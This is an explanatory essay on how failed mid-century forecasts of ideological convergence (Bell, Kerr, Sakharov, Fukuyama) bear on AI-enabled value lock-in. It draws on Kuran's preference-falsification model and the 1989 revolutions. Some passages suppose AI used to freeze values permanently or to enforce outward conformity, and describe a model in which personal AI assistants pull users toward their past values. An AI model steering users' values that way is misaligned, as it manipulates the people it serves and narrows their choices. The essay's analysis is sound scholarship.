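# What failed predictions of ideological convergence imply about AI-enabled value lock-in

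## Value lock-in and forecasts of agreement

Value lock-in is an event after which the values of powerful people and institutions will very likely stay within a much narrower range than was possible before. Writers on the long-term future discuss it mostly in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Such systems might allow a government or an alliance to keep one set of values in force for an extremely long time. Forecasts of agreement are older, and since the 1950s prominent scholars have predicted that political ideologies would fade, that capitalism and communism would merge, that Western values would spread with wealth, that religion would disappear, and that liberal democracy would end ideological competition. Most of these forecasts failed, at least as originally stated.

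The failed predictions matter to lock-in because the effect of using AI to fix the values that seem settled today depends on whether those values would otherwise have changed. AI that held today's agreements in place would make little difference to history if they would have lasted anyway, but if they would have broken up as earlier ones did, it would prevent changes, good or bad, that nobody alive can foresee.

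How settled a value feels may be a poor guide to whether it will last. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) asked 82 British and 135 Chinese undergraduates to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as power and achievement, on a scale from −1 to 7. The students rated each value as it stood today, and then either as it had stood ten years earlier or as it would stand ten years later. British students who looked back recalled an average shift of 1.61 points, while those who looked ahead expected only 1.09. Among the Chinese students the two figures hardly differed (1.18 and 1.10), so this gap is not universal. Nobody checked the students' expectations against what happened later, and for a 22-year-old, the past ten years reach back into childhood.

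### What counts as lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define global value lock-in in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). It happens at a particular time if powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values before then, but afterward all hold values from a much smaller subset and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The lock-in need not be permanent, but they apply the term only to cases that last at least millions of years, or until the civilization ends.

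Suppose ten religions compete for the loyalty of the world's governments, and any of them might win. A war then leaves one alliance in control of every army. Its members follow two of the ten religions and can reliably keep followers of the other eight out of power for good. This is value lock-in because none of those eight can ever govern, even though followers of the two ruling religions still quarrel and the laws keep changing.

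The philosopher Toby Ord's earlier definition, in *The Precipice* (2020), depended on whether key aspects of a civilization's future had become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because whether change is possible depends on who is supposed to make it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a difficult case in which the people in power could change their views and reshape society at any time but never will, so the outcome is the same as if they couldn't. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their newer definition puts a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions in the same class as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

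A value can last a very long time without being locked in. *What is value lock-in*, the text of an explanatory video, gives Confucianism as an example of lock-in because every Chinese dynasty from the Han onward embraced it. But the last dynasty fell in 1912, and the Communist government suppressed Confucian teaching after 1949. Powerful actors were able to drop Confucianism within two generations, so it was long-lived but not locked in. Formation Research, a group that studies these risks, uses a looser definition in *What is lock-in*. It counts any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, including the Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza. This makes lock-in easier to measure, but it merges how long something has lasted with how likely it is to end. Under the stricter definition, a constitution that came into force yesterday might qualify as lock-in even though two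 thousand years of Confucian government do not.

A regime can survive without its values being locked in. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 and has since replaced central planning with a largely market economy. Values can also outlive the governments that first adopted them. MacAskill points to the founders of the United States, whose liberal values have lasted for about 250 years in modified but recognisable form. He thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether any individual or regime does, though he expects a world dictator would probably try to secure both.

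### Four kinds of consensus

A value consensus is wide agreement, within a stated group, on how society should be run or how people should live. Leaving the group unstated causes a lot of confusion.

Some forecasts of agreement concern only a few hundred intellectuals. The scholars who announced the end of ideology in the 1950s were mainly describing writers and academics like themselves. Agreement in such a small group can form and break up quickly, and the public may not share it.

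Agreement in mass opinion, meaning what most people in a country believe, is different from agreement between countries. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured the two separately with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions since 1981. They measured agreement between countries by the spread of the countries' average answers, and agreement within a country by the spread of individual answers. Across 76 countries, the averages moved apart on 27 of 40 values between 1981 and 2022, although for the seven values that diverged most, the gap levelled off in the later surveys.

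Australia and Pakistan show that agreement can grow within a country while the gap between countries widens. When the survey first reached each country, 39 per cent of Australian respondents and 32 per cent of Pakistani respondents named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18 per cent in Australia and 49 per cent in Pakistan. Australians had come closer to agreeing with one another, which would have looked like a growing consensus to anyone studying Australia alone. But Pakistanis had moved to an almost even split, and the gap between the two countries had grown from 7 points to 31.

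People may only behave as if they agreed. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for when social or political pressure leads people to publicly state views they do not privately hold. Many citizens of communist Eastern Europe hid their dislike of their governments, so the governments looked secure until 1989, when enough people lost their fear of speaking. Much of what observers report is therefore apparent consensus, meaning agreement that is visible from outside, whether or not people privately hold it or will go on holding it.

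The definition of lock-in refers to powerful actors, not to any of these groups as such. Lock-in could happen while the public was deeply divided, and even a united public would not prevent it if the people in power disagreed with it. AI could also lock in one kind of consensus but not another. For example, a government with automated police might make outward conformity permanent while private opinion kept changing.

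### Agreement and permanence

A convergence forecast is a prediction that societies or groups with different values will come to share the same ones. A prediction that values will stop changing is a separate claim, and either can come true without the other.

Comparing two standard models of opinion shows how opinions can stop changing without converging. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on both. In the DeGroot model of 1974, each person repeatedly moves to a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions, and under mild conditions everyone ends up with the same opinion. The Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990 adds a pull back toward each person's original opinion, so the group usually settles into a fixed pattern of disagreement. One can just as easily imagine a world in which all countries share the same values, but those values gradually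 change from one century to the next.

Francis Fukuyama's 1989 essay on the end of history argued that one side of the ideological contest had won outright and that no rival system would replace it. IEA's *Classics revisited*, a British think tank's retrospective on the essay, quotes the passage in which he distinguishes this thesis from the end of ideology and from a merger of capitalism and socialism.

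A failed forecast of convergence does not show that values are unstable, because two camps that never merge may each have held stable values all along. Evidence that consensus is fragile has to come from cases where agreement formed and then broke up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that most people might still arrive at fairly similar ideas of what is good if they reflected for long enough. If so, locking in the values they eventually reached would take little away from anyone, while locking in values at an earlier stage would take away more.

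### The argument in three steps

The history of these forecasts can support an argument about AI, which runs as follows.

1. Past consensuses that looked final did not last.
2. Today's consensus would therefore probably change too, if nothing intervened.
3. Advanced AI could prevent that change, so it would alter the course of history and not merely preserve something that was already stable.

Freddie deBoer's essay *History is Long and There's Nothing Special About Now* states the historical premise bluntly. Replying to Fukuyama, he writes that people keep coming to believe that the system they live in is the end of history, and they keep being wrong. But a list of failures can exaggerate how often consensus breaks down, because failed predictions of permanence are easier to remember than agreements that quietly held. DeBoer's own figures give this worry some support. Humans lived in small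 foraging bands for 300,000 years and have had agriculture and civilization for perhaps 4 per cent as long, or about 12,000 years, so anyone who expected no change would have been right for nearly all of that time.

The inference from past to present is also weak because it holds only if the causes that ended earlier agreements still affect today's. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. A long record of change does not show that change will continue, and today's consensus could in principle be the one that lasts.

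Whether a consensus counts as permanent also depends on the period considered. If a consensus has a one in a thousand chance of ending in any given year, and that chance never falls, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and roughly one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. For someone concerned with the next few decades, it is effectively permanent. Over the span of a lock-in lasting millions of years, it is almost certain to change, and that conclusion requires very little historical evidence.

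The claim that AI could enable lock-in starts from the observation that rulers have often wanted to stop change and could not. Karnofsky notes in *Weak point in “most important century”* that emperors and dictators died, new generations replaced old ones, and outsiders could attack. AI might remove some of these obstacles. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compared present-day society to molten glass, which a glassblower can still shape but which may soon set, and he saw a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" in history. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, lists that pattern among three contentious claims on which a key strain of the book's argument depends. The weak point of the claim about AI is that showing lock-in is feasible, which is mainly what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman try to do, leaves open whether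 anyone will attempt it and whether it would work.

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that AI would lock in values. AI systems need not die, but firms, cities and nations do not die of old age either, and their values often change greatly. Software can last indefinitely too, yet it still decays. Hanson also objects that MacAskill conflates two routes to fixed values. A single power might take over the world and enforce its own values, or free competition might continue until the values best at winning had become the most common. Only a takeover could preserve something like today's consensus, because competition would change values before they settled, perhaps into ones that nobody now would choose. Karnofsky regards military competition as the source of change that technology is least likely to remove.

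AI might also hold values back without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant learns its user's past values and pulls the user toward them, while institutions gradually adjust to what the public believes. In the long run, norms in this society move at a speed of

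v = v₀ / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

Here v₀ is the speed at which outside forces such as new technology push norms along. Institutions follow public opinion at rate κ, and people learn from their circumstances at rate w. α is the strength of the assistants' pull, and λ is the rate at which they update their picture of the user. If κ and w are equal, norms move at half of v₀ with no pull from the assistants, and at a tenth of v₀ when the pull is eight times the updating rate. The result comes from equations and simulations, without data from real users, and it assumes that assistants influence people in this way. Even within the model, the speed never reaches zero, however strong the pull, so assistants of this kind would delay changes in values without locking any in.

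## The end of ideology, forecast in the 1950s

In the mid-1950s several Western sociologists concluded that the great political doctrines of the nineteenth century had lost their power. Edward Shils published an essay called "The End of Ideology?" in 1955, and Raymond Aron ended *The Opium of the Intellectuals*, published the same year, with a chapter headed "The End of the Ideological Age?". Seymour Martin Lipset took up the theme in *Political Man* (1960). Daniel Bell's essay collection *The End of Ideology* (1960) made the phrase famous.

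Shils and Bell used the word "ideology" narrowly. In *Ideology and Civility*, Shils described ideological politics as politics based on one comprehensive set of beliefs that overrides every other consideration. Such beliefs give supreme importance to a single group, such as the nation or the proletariat, and treat some other group as the source of all evil. According to the reference entry *end-of-ideology thesis*, Bell thought an ideology also had to be passionate and aim to transform a whole way of life. In this sense, a communist who judges novels and marriages by whether they serve the revolution has an ideology, but a voter who only wants lower taxes does not.

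Bell thought that a "rough consensus among intellectuals" had replaced the old doctrines. According to *Daniel Bell* (2000), a profile in Prospect magazine, he meant that they accepted the welfare state, a mixed economy (private firms alongside public ownership and regulation) and political pluralism. Aron's view was much the same. According to Hodges, a critic of the thesis, Aron held that people increasingly wanted a system that raised total output and narrowed status differences with as little friction as possible.

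Lipset made the boldest claim, that "the fundamental political problems of the industrial revolution have been solved" (quoted in Dennis Wrong's *Reflections on the End of Ideology*). Lipset argued that workers had won citizenship in industry and politics, conservatives had accepted the welfare state, and the democratic left had learned that a stronger state endangered freedom more than it solved economic problems.

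Bell's own conclusion was more limited. "In the West, among the intellectuals, the old passions are spent," he wrote. He exempted Asia and Africa, where new states were creating ideologies of their own. He mentioned Western workers mainly as a contrast, because he thought their lower expectations had left them more satisfied than the intellectuals. He thought young intellectuals were discontented, since they still had the emotional energy for a cause and found the "middle way" deadening. On Bell's account, intellectuals still wanted a doctrine to believe in after they had given up the old ones, which gave little reason to expect the calm to last.

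Aron was also cautious. In a 1956 reply to his critics, he warned against doctrinairism, by which he meant giving one doctrine universal value. His example was the demand that the Gold Coast or New Guinea copy British or French elections regardless of local circumstances. He also asked how anyone could know that the next phase of history would be the last, if historical truth becomes visible only in retrospect. He was arguing against Marxists and popularisers of Hegel, but the question applies equally to anyone who announces that the age of ideology is over.

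### The evidence they had

The forecast was based on real changes. Intellectuals had lived through the Moscow show trials, the Nazi–Soviet pact, the concentration camps and the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian revolt in 1956. According to the reference entry *Bell, Daniel*, Bell argued that these catastrophes had destroyed intellectuals' faith in the old systems.

Wrong disliked the complacency he found in Lipset and Bell, but he accepted much of their evidence that capitalism had also changed: welfare laws, redistributive taxes, powerful unions, and agreement among all parties that governments should manage demand to keep people in work. He thought their case for a lasting decline in class conflict was hard to refute. Even the fight between the left and right wings of Britain's Labour Party seemed to him largely about how to win elections.

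Wrong objected that moderation works only if every group with bargaining power is willing to compromise, which Southern segregationists were not. He argued that if liberals valued compromise above all else while segregationists refused to compromise, the moderate position would keep moving toward the segregationists. The consensus on economic questions therefore existed alongside an unresolved conflict over race.

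Bell, Aron and Shils were also less independent of one another than they appear. All three helped plan seminars for the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an international organisation of anti-communist intellectuals, and Bell spent a year in Paris directing them. In a thesis on the Congress, Kamen describes its mission as drawing Western European intellectuals away from communism, and identifies its executive secretary, Michael Josselson, as its liaison with the CIA, which secretly funded it. Their reports that intellectuals agreed may still be true, but they should count as closer to one observation than three, because the men were colleagues who attended the same seminars.

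### Mills's reply

C. Wright Mills, a radical sociologist at Columbia University, attacked the thesis in *Letter to the New Left* (1960), above all as a fashion that was already passing. He wrote that if the phrase "end of ideology" meant anything, it applied to "self-selected circles of intellectuals in the richer countries", and that audiences in Latin America, Africa or Asia would laugh at it. He also considered the thesis itself an ideology, because its supporters attacked Marxism without examining their own liberal assumptions.

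Mills expected the young intelligentsia to bring change, and he drew his examples from the spring and early summer of 1960. Students had helped bring down Syngman Rhee's government in South Korea, rioted before the military takeover in Turkey, and forced the cancellation of President Eisenhower's visit to Japan. Black and white students were protesting together in the American South.

In *Vulgar Sociology*, Bell accused Mills of contradicting himself by claiming that America had not essentially changed in half a century and then describing what was new about its power structures. But the two men disagreed less than they seemed to about how far the consensus reached. Bell, like Mills, had limited it to Western intellectuals, and neither man had measured what everyone else believed.

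### What the public believed

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) sorted a national sample of Americans by the ideas they used to judge politics. He used interviews in which they talked freely about the parties and candidates of 1956.

| How people judged parties and candidates | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| Relied on an abstract scale, nearly always liberal to conservative | 2.5% |
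| Mentioned such a scale but used it little or uncertainly | 9% |
| Asked which groups would gain or lose | 42% |
| Credited or blamed a party for good or bad times, or for a single policy | 24% |
| Mentioned no policy at all | 22.5% |

Only about one in nine Americans used anything like an ideology, even by Converse's loose definition. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood for the working man against the rich, but he strongly agreed that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

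Converse tested whether people had coherent views that they could not put into words. He measured how well a person's answer on one issue predicted their answer on another, using a coefficient that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Across domestic issues, the average was 0.53 among candidates for Congress in 1958 but only 0.23 among the public. He also asked the same people the same questions about two years apart. On a typical issue, about 13 in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected from guessing. If everyone either held a fixed opinion or answered at random, that would mean only six in 20 had a fixed opinion. Later critics, including the political scientist Christopher Achen in 1975, blamed much of this instability on vague survey questions. That objection applies less to the findings from the open interviews, where people chose their own words.

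The least stable answers were about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and power, the central question of the mixed economy. Intellectuals may have settled this question among themselves, but many ordinary Americans seem hardly to have considered it.

Converse also explained that commentators could mistake a shift in elite opinion for a shift in public opinion because they mostly discuss politics with one another. Many had interpreted Eisenhower's 1952 election as a public turn from liberal reform toward moderation. But the Democrats who voted for Eisenhower came disproportionately from the bottom two rows of the table, the people least likely to think in such terms. Better-informed Democrats who voted for him often did so despite his friendliness to business, because they admired his war record or hoped he would end the Korean War.

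Most Americans had no ideology to give up. The apparent consensus of the quiet 1950s gave little indication of what the public would accept later. Using Converse's categories, Wattenberg (2019) found in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* that the share of Americans with well-developed political belief systems had risen substantially since 2000.

### The 1960s and after

In *The Mood of Three Generations*, an essay first printed in 1955, Bell suggested that the radicals of the 1930s "may well have been the last radical generation for a time". But a new radical generation soon emerged. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), which became the main organisation of the American student left, circulated mimeographed copies of Mills's letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critic and Crusader*. By the end of the 1960s, the civil rights movement and the protests against the Vietnam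 War had made conflict over basic principles a normal part of American politics again. Todd Gitlin, a former SDS leader, told Prospect that the New Left had been "proud to be ideological" and had seen Bell as complacent.

Bell himself estimated that fewer than 20,000 of the four million young Americans in high school and college, or half of one per cent, took part in radical activity in the 1930s. Yet he wrote that they coloured the whole decade, as a drop of dye colours cloth. If so small a minority could set the political tone of the 1930s, its disappearance in the 1950s was weak evidence that the wider society agreed, and another small minority could revive radical politics.

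Surveys of trust in government also show how abruptly the mood changed. In 1958 the University of Michigan's election survey began asking Americans how often they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right. That year 73 per cent said always or most of the time, and in 1964, 77 per cent did. By 1980 the share had fallen to about a quarter, and since 2007 it has rarely been above 30 per cent. People of any political outlook can distrust a government, so the question does not directly measure ideology. But anyone who checked the figures in 1964 would have seen trust rising, shortly before it collapsed.

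Congress divided more slowly. Political scientists rank its members from liberal to conservative by their votes. In the early 1970s, well over a hundred House Republicans were to the left of the most conservative Democrat, and by the mid-2000s no Republican in either chamber was. The earlier overlap came partly from the racial conflict that worried Wrong. Segregationist Southerners and Northern liberals were both Democrats, so their deep disagreement divided the party and did little to separate it from the Republicans.

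The right attacked the economic part of the consensus. After the inflation and slow growth of the 1970s, Margaret Thatcher's governments in Britain sold state-owned companies such as British Telecom and British Gas, and weakened the unions. In the United States, the top rate of federal income tax fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. The welfare state was harder to cut. US federal spending was about a fifth of national output at both the start and end of the 1980s, and Prospect notes that the free-market right never won popular support for an all-out attack on the state.

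In 2000 Prospect described the politics of Tony Blair and Bill Clinton as the fulfilment of Bell's prediction, which gives Bell too much credit. Blair's Labour Party had given up its commitment to public ownership in 1995, so the consensus of 2000 lay well to the right of the one Bell had described in 1960. These two periods of consensus, separated by a long conflict, are not evidence of one stable set of values.

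### How Bell and Aron defended the thesis

Bell complained in *The End of Ideology Revisited (Part I)* (1988) that people knew the title of his book better than its contents. He wrote that critics had treated the radicalism of the 1960s as a refutation, although he had said that new ideologies would come from the Third World. He had indeed predicted this, and Western students of the 1960s did take inspiration from Cuba, China and Vietnam. The book's 1960 conclusion also mentioned a "new Left", which Bell credited with "passion and energy, but little definition of the future".

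Bell also judged the student movement's weaknesses well. In the late 1960s he predicted that SDS would be destroyed by its own style, because it lived on turbulence and could not organise for lasting change. SDS broke apart in 1969. But although he had noticed the movement, nothing in his conclusion would have prepared a reader for how far the protests would upset American politics within ten years. His remark about the last radical generation is hard to score, because "for a time" could mean five years or fifty.

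Aron conceded more in a 1977 essay that Bell quotes. He still maintained that nobody had refuted the central diagnosis, since no ideological system was ready to replace Marxism-Leninism if it died out. The mistake, he thought, had been to confuse systematic doctrine, fanaticism, and the hope of a coming perfect age with one another. Contrary to what many had expected, the decline of the last great doctrine "did not promote a pragmatic approach to politics", and widespread social protest followed instead.

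Aron's distinction is the fairest basis for judging the forecast. The claim about doctrine has held up well in the West, where no comprehensive system has since won the following that Marxism once had. Support for the welfare state and competitive elections also lasted. Agreement on the mixed economy held for about 25 years after the war. The expectation that politics would become practical problem-solving failed within a decade of Bell's book.

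The forecast failed partly because the older intellectuals had become moderate through their own experience of Stalin, Hitler and the Depression, and they could not pass that experience on. Bell himself had already observed in 1960 that the new generation had "no meaningful memory of these old debates". Younger people learned instead from Vietnam, the struggle over segregation and the inflation of the 1970s, and many of them reached different conclusions.

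## The expected merger of capitalism and communism

While Bell and Aron were describing the West, other scholars made the bolder forecast that the United States and the Soviet Union were turning into the same kind of society, whatever their leaders professed. Weinberg (1969), in *The Problem of the Convergence of Industrial Societies*, traces this idea to the eighteenth-century French philosophes, who thought that people were the same everywhere and that their societies would therefore come to be organised alike.

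By the 1960s sociologists had narrowed the idea to a hypothesis about economic development. According to the reference entry *Convergence Theories*, the hypothesis was that countries at similar levels of development grow more alike in their work, class structure, families, schools and governments. Some theorists also expected poorer countries to follow the West, but the most dramatic prediction was that the two superpowers would both move toward a system between capitalism and communism.

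### How industry was supposed to make societies alike

The classic account is *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), by the labour economist Clark Kerr, then president of the University of California, and his colleagues John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers. It argues that industry has effects of its own no matter who owns the factories, in reply to Marxists, who equated industrial society with capitalism.

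Soviet planners modelled the steelworks at Magnitogorsk, in the Urals, on the one at Gary, Indiana. Managers at both want to make steel cheaply, and only a few methods achieve that, so the two plants end up with similar furnaces. They then need similar workers, such as metallurgists, electricians and accountants. Because the technology keeps changing, workers have to retrain and change jobs, and sons can no longer count on their fathers' trades. Schools therefore expand and teach more science, engineering and management. To get competent metallurgists, employers also have to hire for skill, whatever a candidate's family background.

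Large plants also need rules about who gives orders to whom, how much each job pays, and what happens when a worker is late or injured. Kerr and his colleagues called this a "web of rules" and expected governments to help administer it, and to provide more public services as cities grew. They also expected educated workers to want a say in the rules. A government can force unskilled labourers to work, they argued, but it needs its engineers to cooperate willingly, so even a dictatorship would have to loosen its control.

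In the book's final chapter, the four economists call the expected outcome "pluralistic industrialism". The state, large enterprises and occupational associations would share power. "Memos will flow instead of blood," the economists wrote, as these groups fight over the rules in offices and committees.

Each step of this argument is weaker than the one before. Physics and cost limit the ways to make steel, and a steel industry needs trained people. But steelmaking technology does not determine whether newspapers are free or who may stand for election. The political conclusion depends on the claim that skilled workers will demand a say in government and that rulers will have to grant it.

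Kerr and his colleagues were also less committed to convergence than their reputation suggests. *Convergence Theories* points out that they never presented their book as a theory of convergence and gave equal attention to what would keep industrial countries different. They listed long-established national institutions, culture, when a country industrialised, its dominant industry, and its population size and density. They also thought much depended on who led industrialisation, since a middle class, a royal dynasty, colonial administrators, nationalists and revolutionary intellectuals would each go about it differently.

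Kerr was less guarded about ideology, and extended Bell's thesis to the Soviet Union. In lectures at Cambridge in 1967–68, he described both liberalism and socialism as historically exhausted, according to a review of the published text, *Marshall, Marx and Modern Times* (1970). He thought the struggle between capitalism and socialism no longer shaped the world, and that the important conflicts now took place within a single industrial society that included the socialist countries.

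### What each author expected to merge

Pitirim Sorokin, a Russian-born sociologist whom the Bolsheviks had expelled in 1922, made the broadest forecast. In a 1960 article, he predicted that the United States and the Soviet Union would converge on a "mixed sociocultural type", neither capitalist nor communist, that kept the best of each. He looked for signs of this in science, law, education, the arts, religion and the family as well as in economics and politics. He expected the two societies' values to merge along with their institutions.

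The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen limited his 1961 argument to how economies are run. Communist planners had discovered that they needed professional managers, unequal wages and meaningful prices. Western governments had meanwhile adopted public ownership, planning and heavy taxes on high incomes. Tinbergen thought that both sides were moving by trial and error toward the same optimum, a mixture of central and local decisions. But the best mixture depends on what people want from an economy. If one government cares most about consumption and the other about keeping its party in power, their best arrangements will differ, and trial and error will not make their economies converge.

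John Kenneth Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* (1967) attributed the expected merger to planning by large organisations. A car company spends years and a great deal of money on a new model before it sells one, so it has to plan prices and demand, much as a Soviet ministry would. A Soviet factory can use complicated technology only if politicians leave its specialists alone. Galbraith therefore expected corporations and state enterprises to become alike, which would still leave plenty of room for different beliefs.

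Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, saw convergence as a goal to work toward. In an essay that circulated illegally in 1968, he argued that the alternative was nuclear war. He wanted socialist countries to gain intellectual freedom and capitalist countries to adopt social reforms, and he set out a hopeful four-stage timetable. The last stage, between 1980 and 2000, would narrow the remaining differences and lead to a world government. The Soviet authorities then removed him from secret work.

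### Objections at the time

The political scientists Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington rejected the forecast in *Political Power: USA/USSR* (1964). They pointed out that most theories of convergence predicted that one side would give way, not that the two would merge. Western theorists expected the Soviet Union to become democratic as it grew richer, while communist theorists expected capitalism to collapse into socialism. Brzezinski and Huntington expected each system to evolve along its own lines, because the Communist Party had both the motive and the means to keep power. They also reasoned that both systems had been successful and were therefore unlikely to change drastically. They were right to doubt the merger, but the same reasoning would have led them to expect the Soviet system to survive.

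John Goldthorpe, a British sociologist, attacked the mechanism in the same year. He argued that pay in the West depended largely on the market, while Soviet pay depended on what the party wanted. Stalin widened wage differences in the 1930s to reward skilled workers, and his successors narrowed them in the 1950s. Soviet technology advanced throughout, so it cannot explain why inequality first rose and then fell. A powerful enough government can override the social structure that industry would otherwise produce.

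In 1971 Goldthorpe added the charge of historicism, the belief that history follows a fixed course that scholars can discover. *Convergence Theories* defends the researchers, saying that critics often attacked a caricature and that few people held the theory in its simple form after the 1960s.

### The evidence before the collapse

Research supported part of the forecast. In 1983 Alex Inkeles and Larry Sirowy compared the school systems of 73 rich and poor countries. Of 30 patterns of change, 14 showed marked convergence, four showed moderate convergence, and only one showed divergence. The rest were variable or mixed. Birth rates in industrial countries differed widely in the early 1950s but were much more alike by the 1970s.

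Other results were less favourable. Inkeles estimated that only about half of his measures of family life had converged. Julia O'Connor found that welfare spending in developed countries diverged between 1960 and 1980, even though they had adopted similar-looking programmes. In the study that bears most directly on values, Duncan Gallie compared oil refineries in Britain and France that used much the same technology, and found consistent differences in what workers thought of authority.

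Inkeles also warned against mistaking parallel change for convergence. If one country raises secondary school attendance from 40 to 60 per cent while another goes from 60 to 80, both are modernising, but the gap between them is still 20 points.

Kerr reviewed the evidence himself in *The Future of Industrial Societies* (1983). He found that industrial countries had become more alike in their technical knowledge, in how they organised production, and in how people worked and lived day to day, but much less so in their economic and political structures and basic beliefs. After two decades, the mechanism he had described in 1960 had produced convergence mainly in work and education. Goldthorpe and Gallie had each given a reason why convergence might not extend further.

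### How the forecast ended

In 1989 the communist governments of Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania lost their monopoly on power, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Most of the new governments held competitive elections and sold state enterprises. Western countries made no matching move toward central planning, and Britain had been selling its state companies for a decade.

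Poland and Sweden today both combine private firms with large public budgets, so a defender of Tinbergen could fairly reply that both sides ended up with a mixed economy. But Western countries already had one by the 1950s, and the Soviet bloc reached it by abandoning its own system. Sakharov's timetable also failed. Some of the freedoms he wanted did come to Eastern Europe, but through the defeat of communism, and no world government followed.

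China is the harder case for Kerr and his colleagues. The Communist Party began to introduce markets in 1978, declared its goal to be a "socialist market economy" in 1992, and opened its membership to private businessmen in 2002. By 2018 officials credited private firms with more than 60 per cent of national output. China has the engineers, universities, managers and large cities that the theory predicted. But its government has not shared power with independent associations or allowed rival parties, so only the economic half of the forecast came true there.

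The main convergence theorists expected gradual change, with each new generation of engineers making the Soviet Union a little more like the United States. None of them had described a sudden collapse. Kerr and his colleagues had expected conflict to move from the streets to offices, yet crowds in the streets did much to bring down the communist governments.

### Why the agreement vanished so fast

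In May 1989 the East German government announced that 98.85 per cent of voters had backed the official candidates in local elections. Church and dissident groups caught officials inflating the count, but most people had still voted for those candidates. In the free election of March 1990, the renamed ruling party won 16 per cent. Few populations change their deepest convictions that much in ten months, so a large part of the earlier support must have been pretence.

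Some months before the Berlin Wall fell, the economist Timur Kuran, whose idea of preference falsification came up earlier, published a theory of unexpected revolutions. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) used the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions as examples. All three had surprised people who had every reason to see them coming. Early in 1917 Lenin, then in exile in Switzerland, predicted that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure in a study of September 1977, 16 months before he fled. *Now out of Never* (Kuran 1991) then applied the theory to Eastern Europe.

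The Czech dissident Václav Havel had described this behaviour in the late 1970s, using the example of a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window. Head office sent him the sign along with his vegetables. He has no interest in the workers of the world, but refusing could get him into trouble, and displaying the sign shows his superiors that he is obedient. Passers-by see one more shopkeeper who appears to support the government.

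In Kuran's model, a person deciding which side to take in public weighs the effect on their reputation and the discomfort of pretending. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters and punishes its opponents, and a larger side can do so more effectively. The model leaves out any hope of changing the government, because one person's choice makes almost no difference to whether that happens.

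Let x be how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of society they expect to side with it openly. They join the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F and f are the rewards of belonging to the opposition and to the government's side, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. Suppose both sides offer the same rewards, which rise one for one with a side's share of society, and N(x) is 0.8x. The condition then becomes S > 0.9 − 0.8x. A complete opponent of the government (x = 1) speaks out once more than 10 per cent of society has done so. An undecided person waits until half of society has spoken out, and a sincere supporter of the government changes sides only after 90 per cent have. Kuran calls this tipping point a person's revolutionary threshold. A complete opponent who values honesty more, with N(x) equal to 1.2x, has a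 threshold below zero and will protest alone, as Havel did.

In *Mentos Regimes*, Helbing restates Kuran's example of a society of ten people. Each person's threshold is the number of open opponents they need to see before becoming one themselves. The third row of the table changes one more threshold.

| Society | Thresholds | Open opponents in the end |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
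| After one person's threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| After the same fall, if the third person had needed 3 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2 |

At the start, only the person with a threshold of 0 protests. Two others would join if they saw two opponents, but they see only one. Then one of these two has a bad encounter with an official and becomes slightly angrier, which lowers their threshold to 1, so they join the first protester. Two protesters are enough to bring in the next person, whose arrival brings in the one after that, and so on until nine people are protesting. The last person has a threshold of 10 and does not join, because there are only nine others.

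The average threshold fell only from 4.7 to 4.6. In the third row the average is 4.7 again, but the movement stops at two people because nobody is willing to be third. A pollster who measured average discontent perfectly still could not tell a society on the edge of revolution from one where the shock would have little effect.

Discontent can also spread without anyone seeing it. Suppose one person has a threshold of 0 and the other nine have a threshold of 2. The nine would now revolt if they saw a second protester, but there is still only one, so the streets look the same as before.

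### What set off 1989

The East European revolutions of 1989 had a larger cause than one person's bad experience. Soviet troops had crushed uprisings in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. After Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, citizens could criticise the system more openly, and it became increasingly clear that he would not send the army to save his allies. This lowered thresholds across the whole bloc at once. The ten-person example shows that a small cause can be enough to start a revolution, but 1989 is weak evidence that a small cause was enough in practice.

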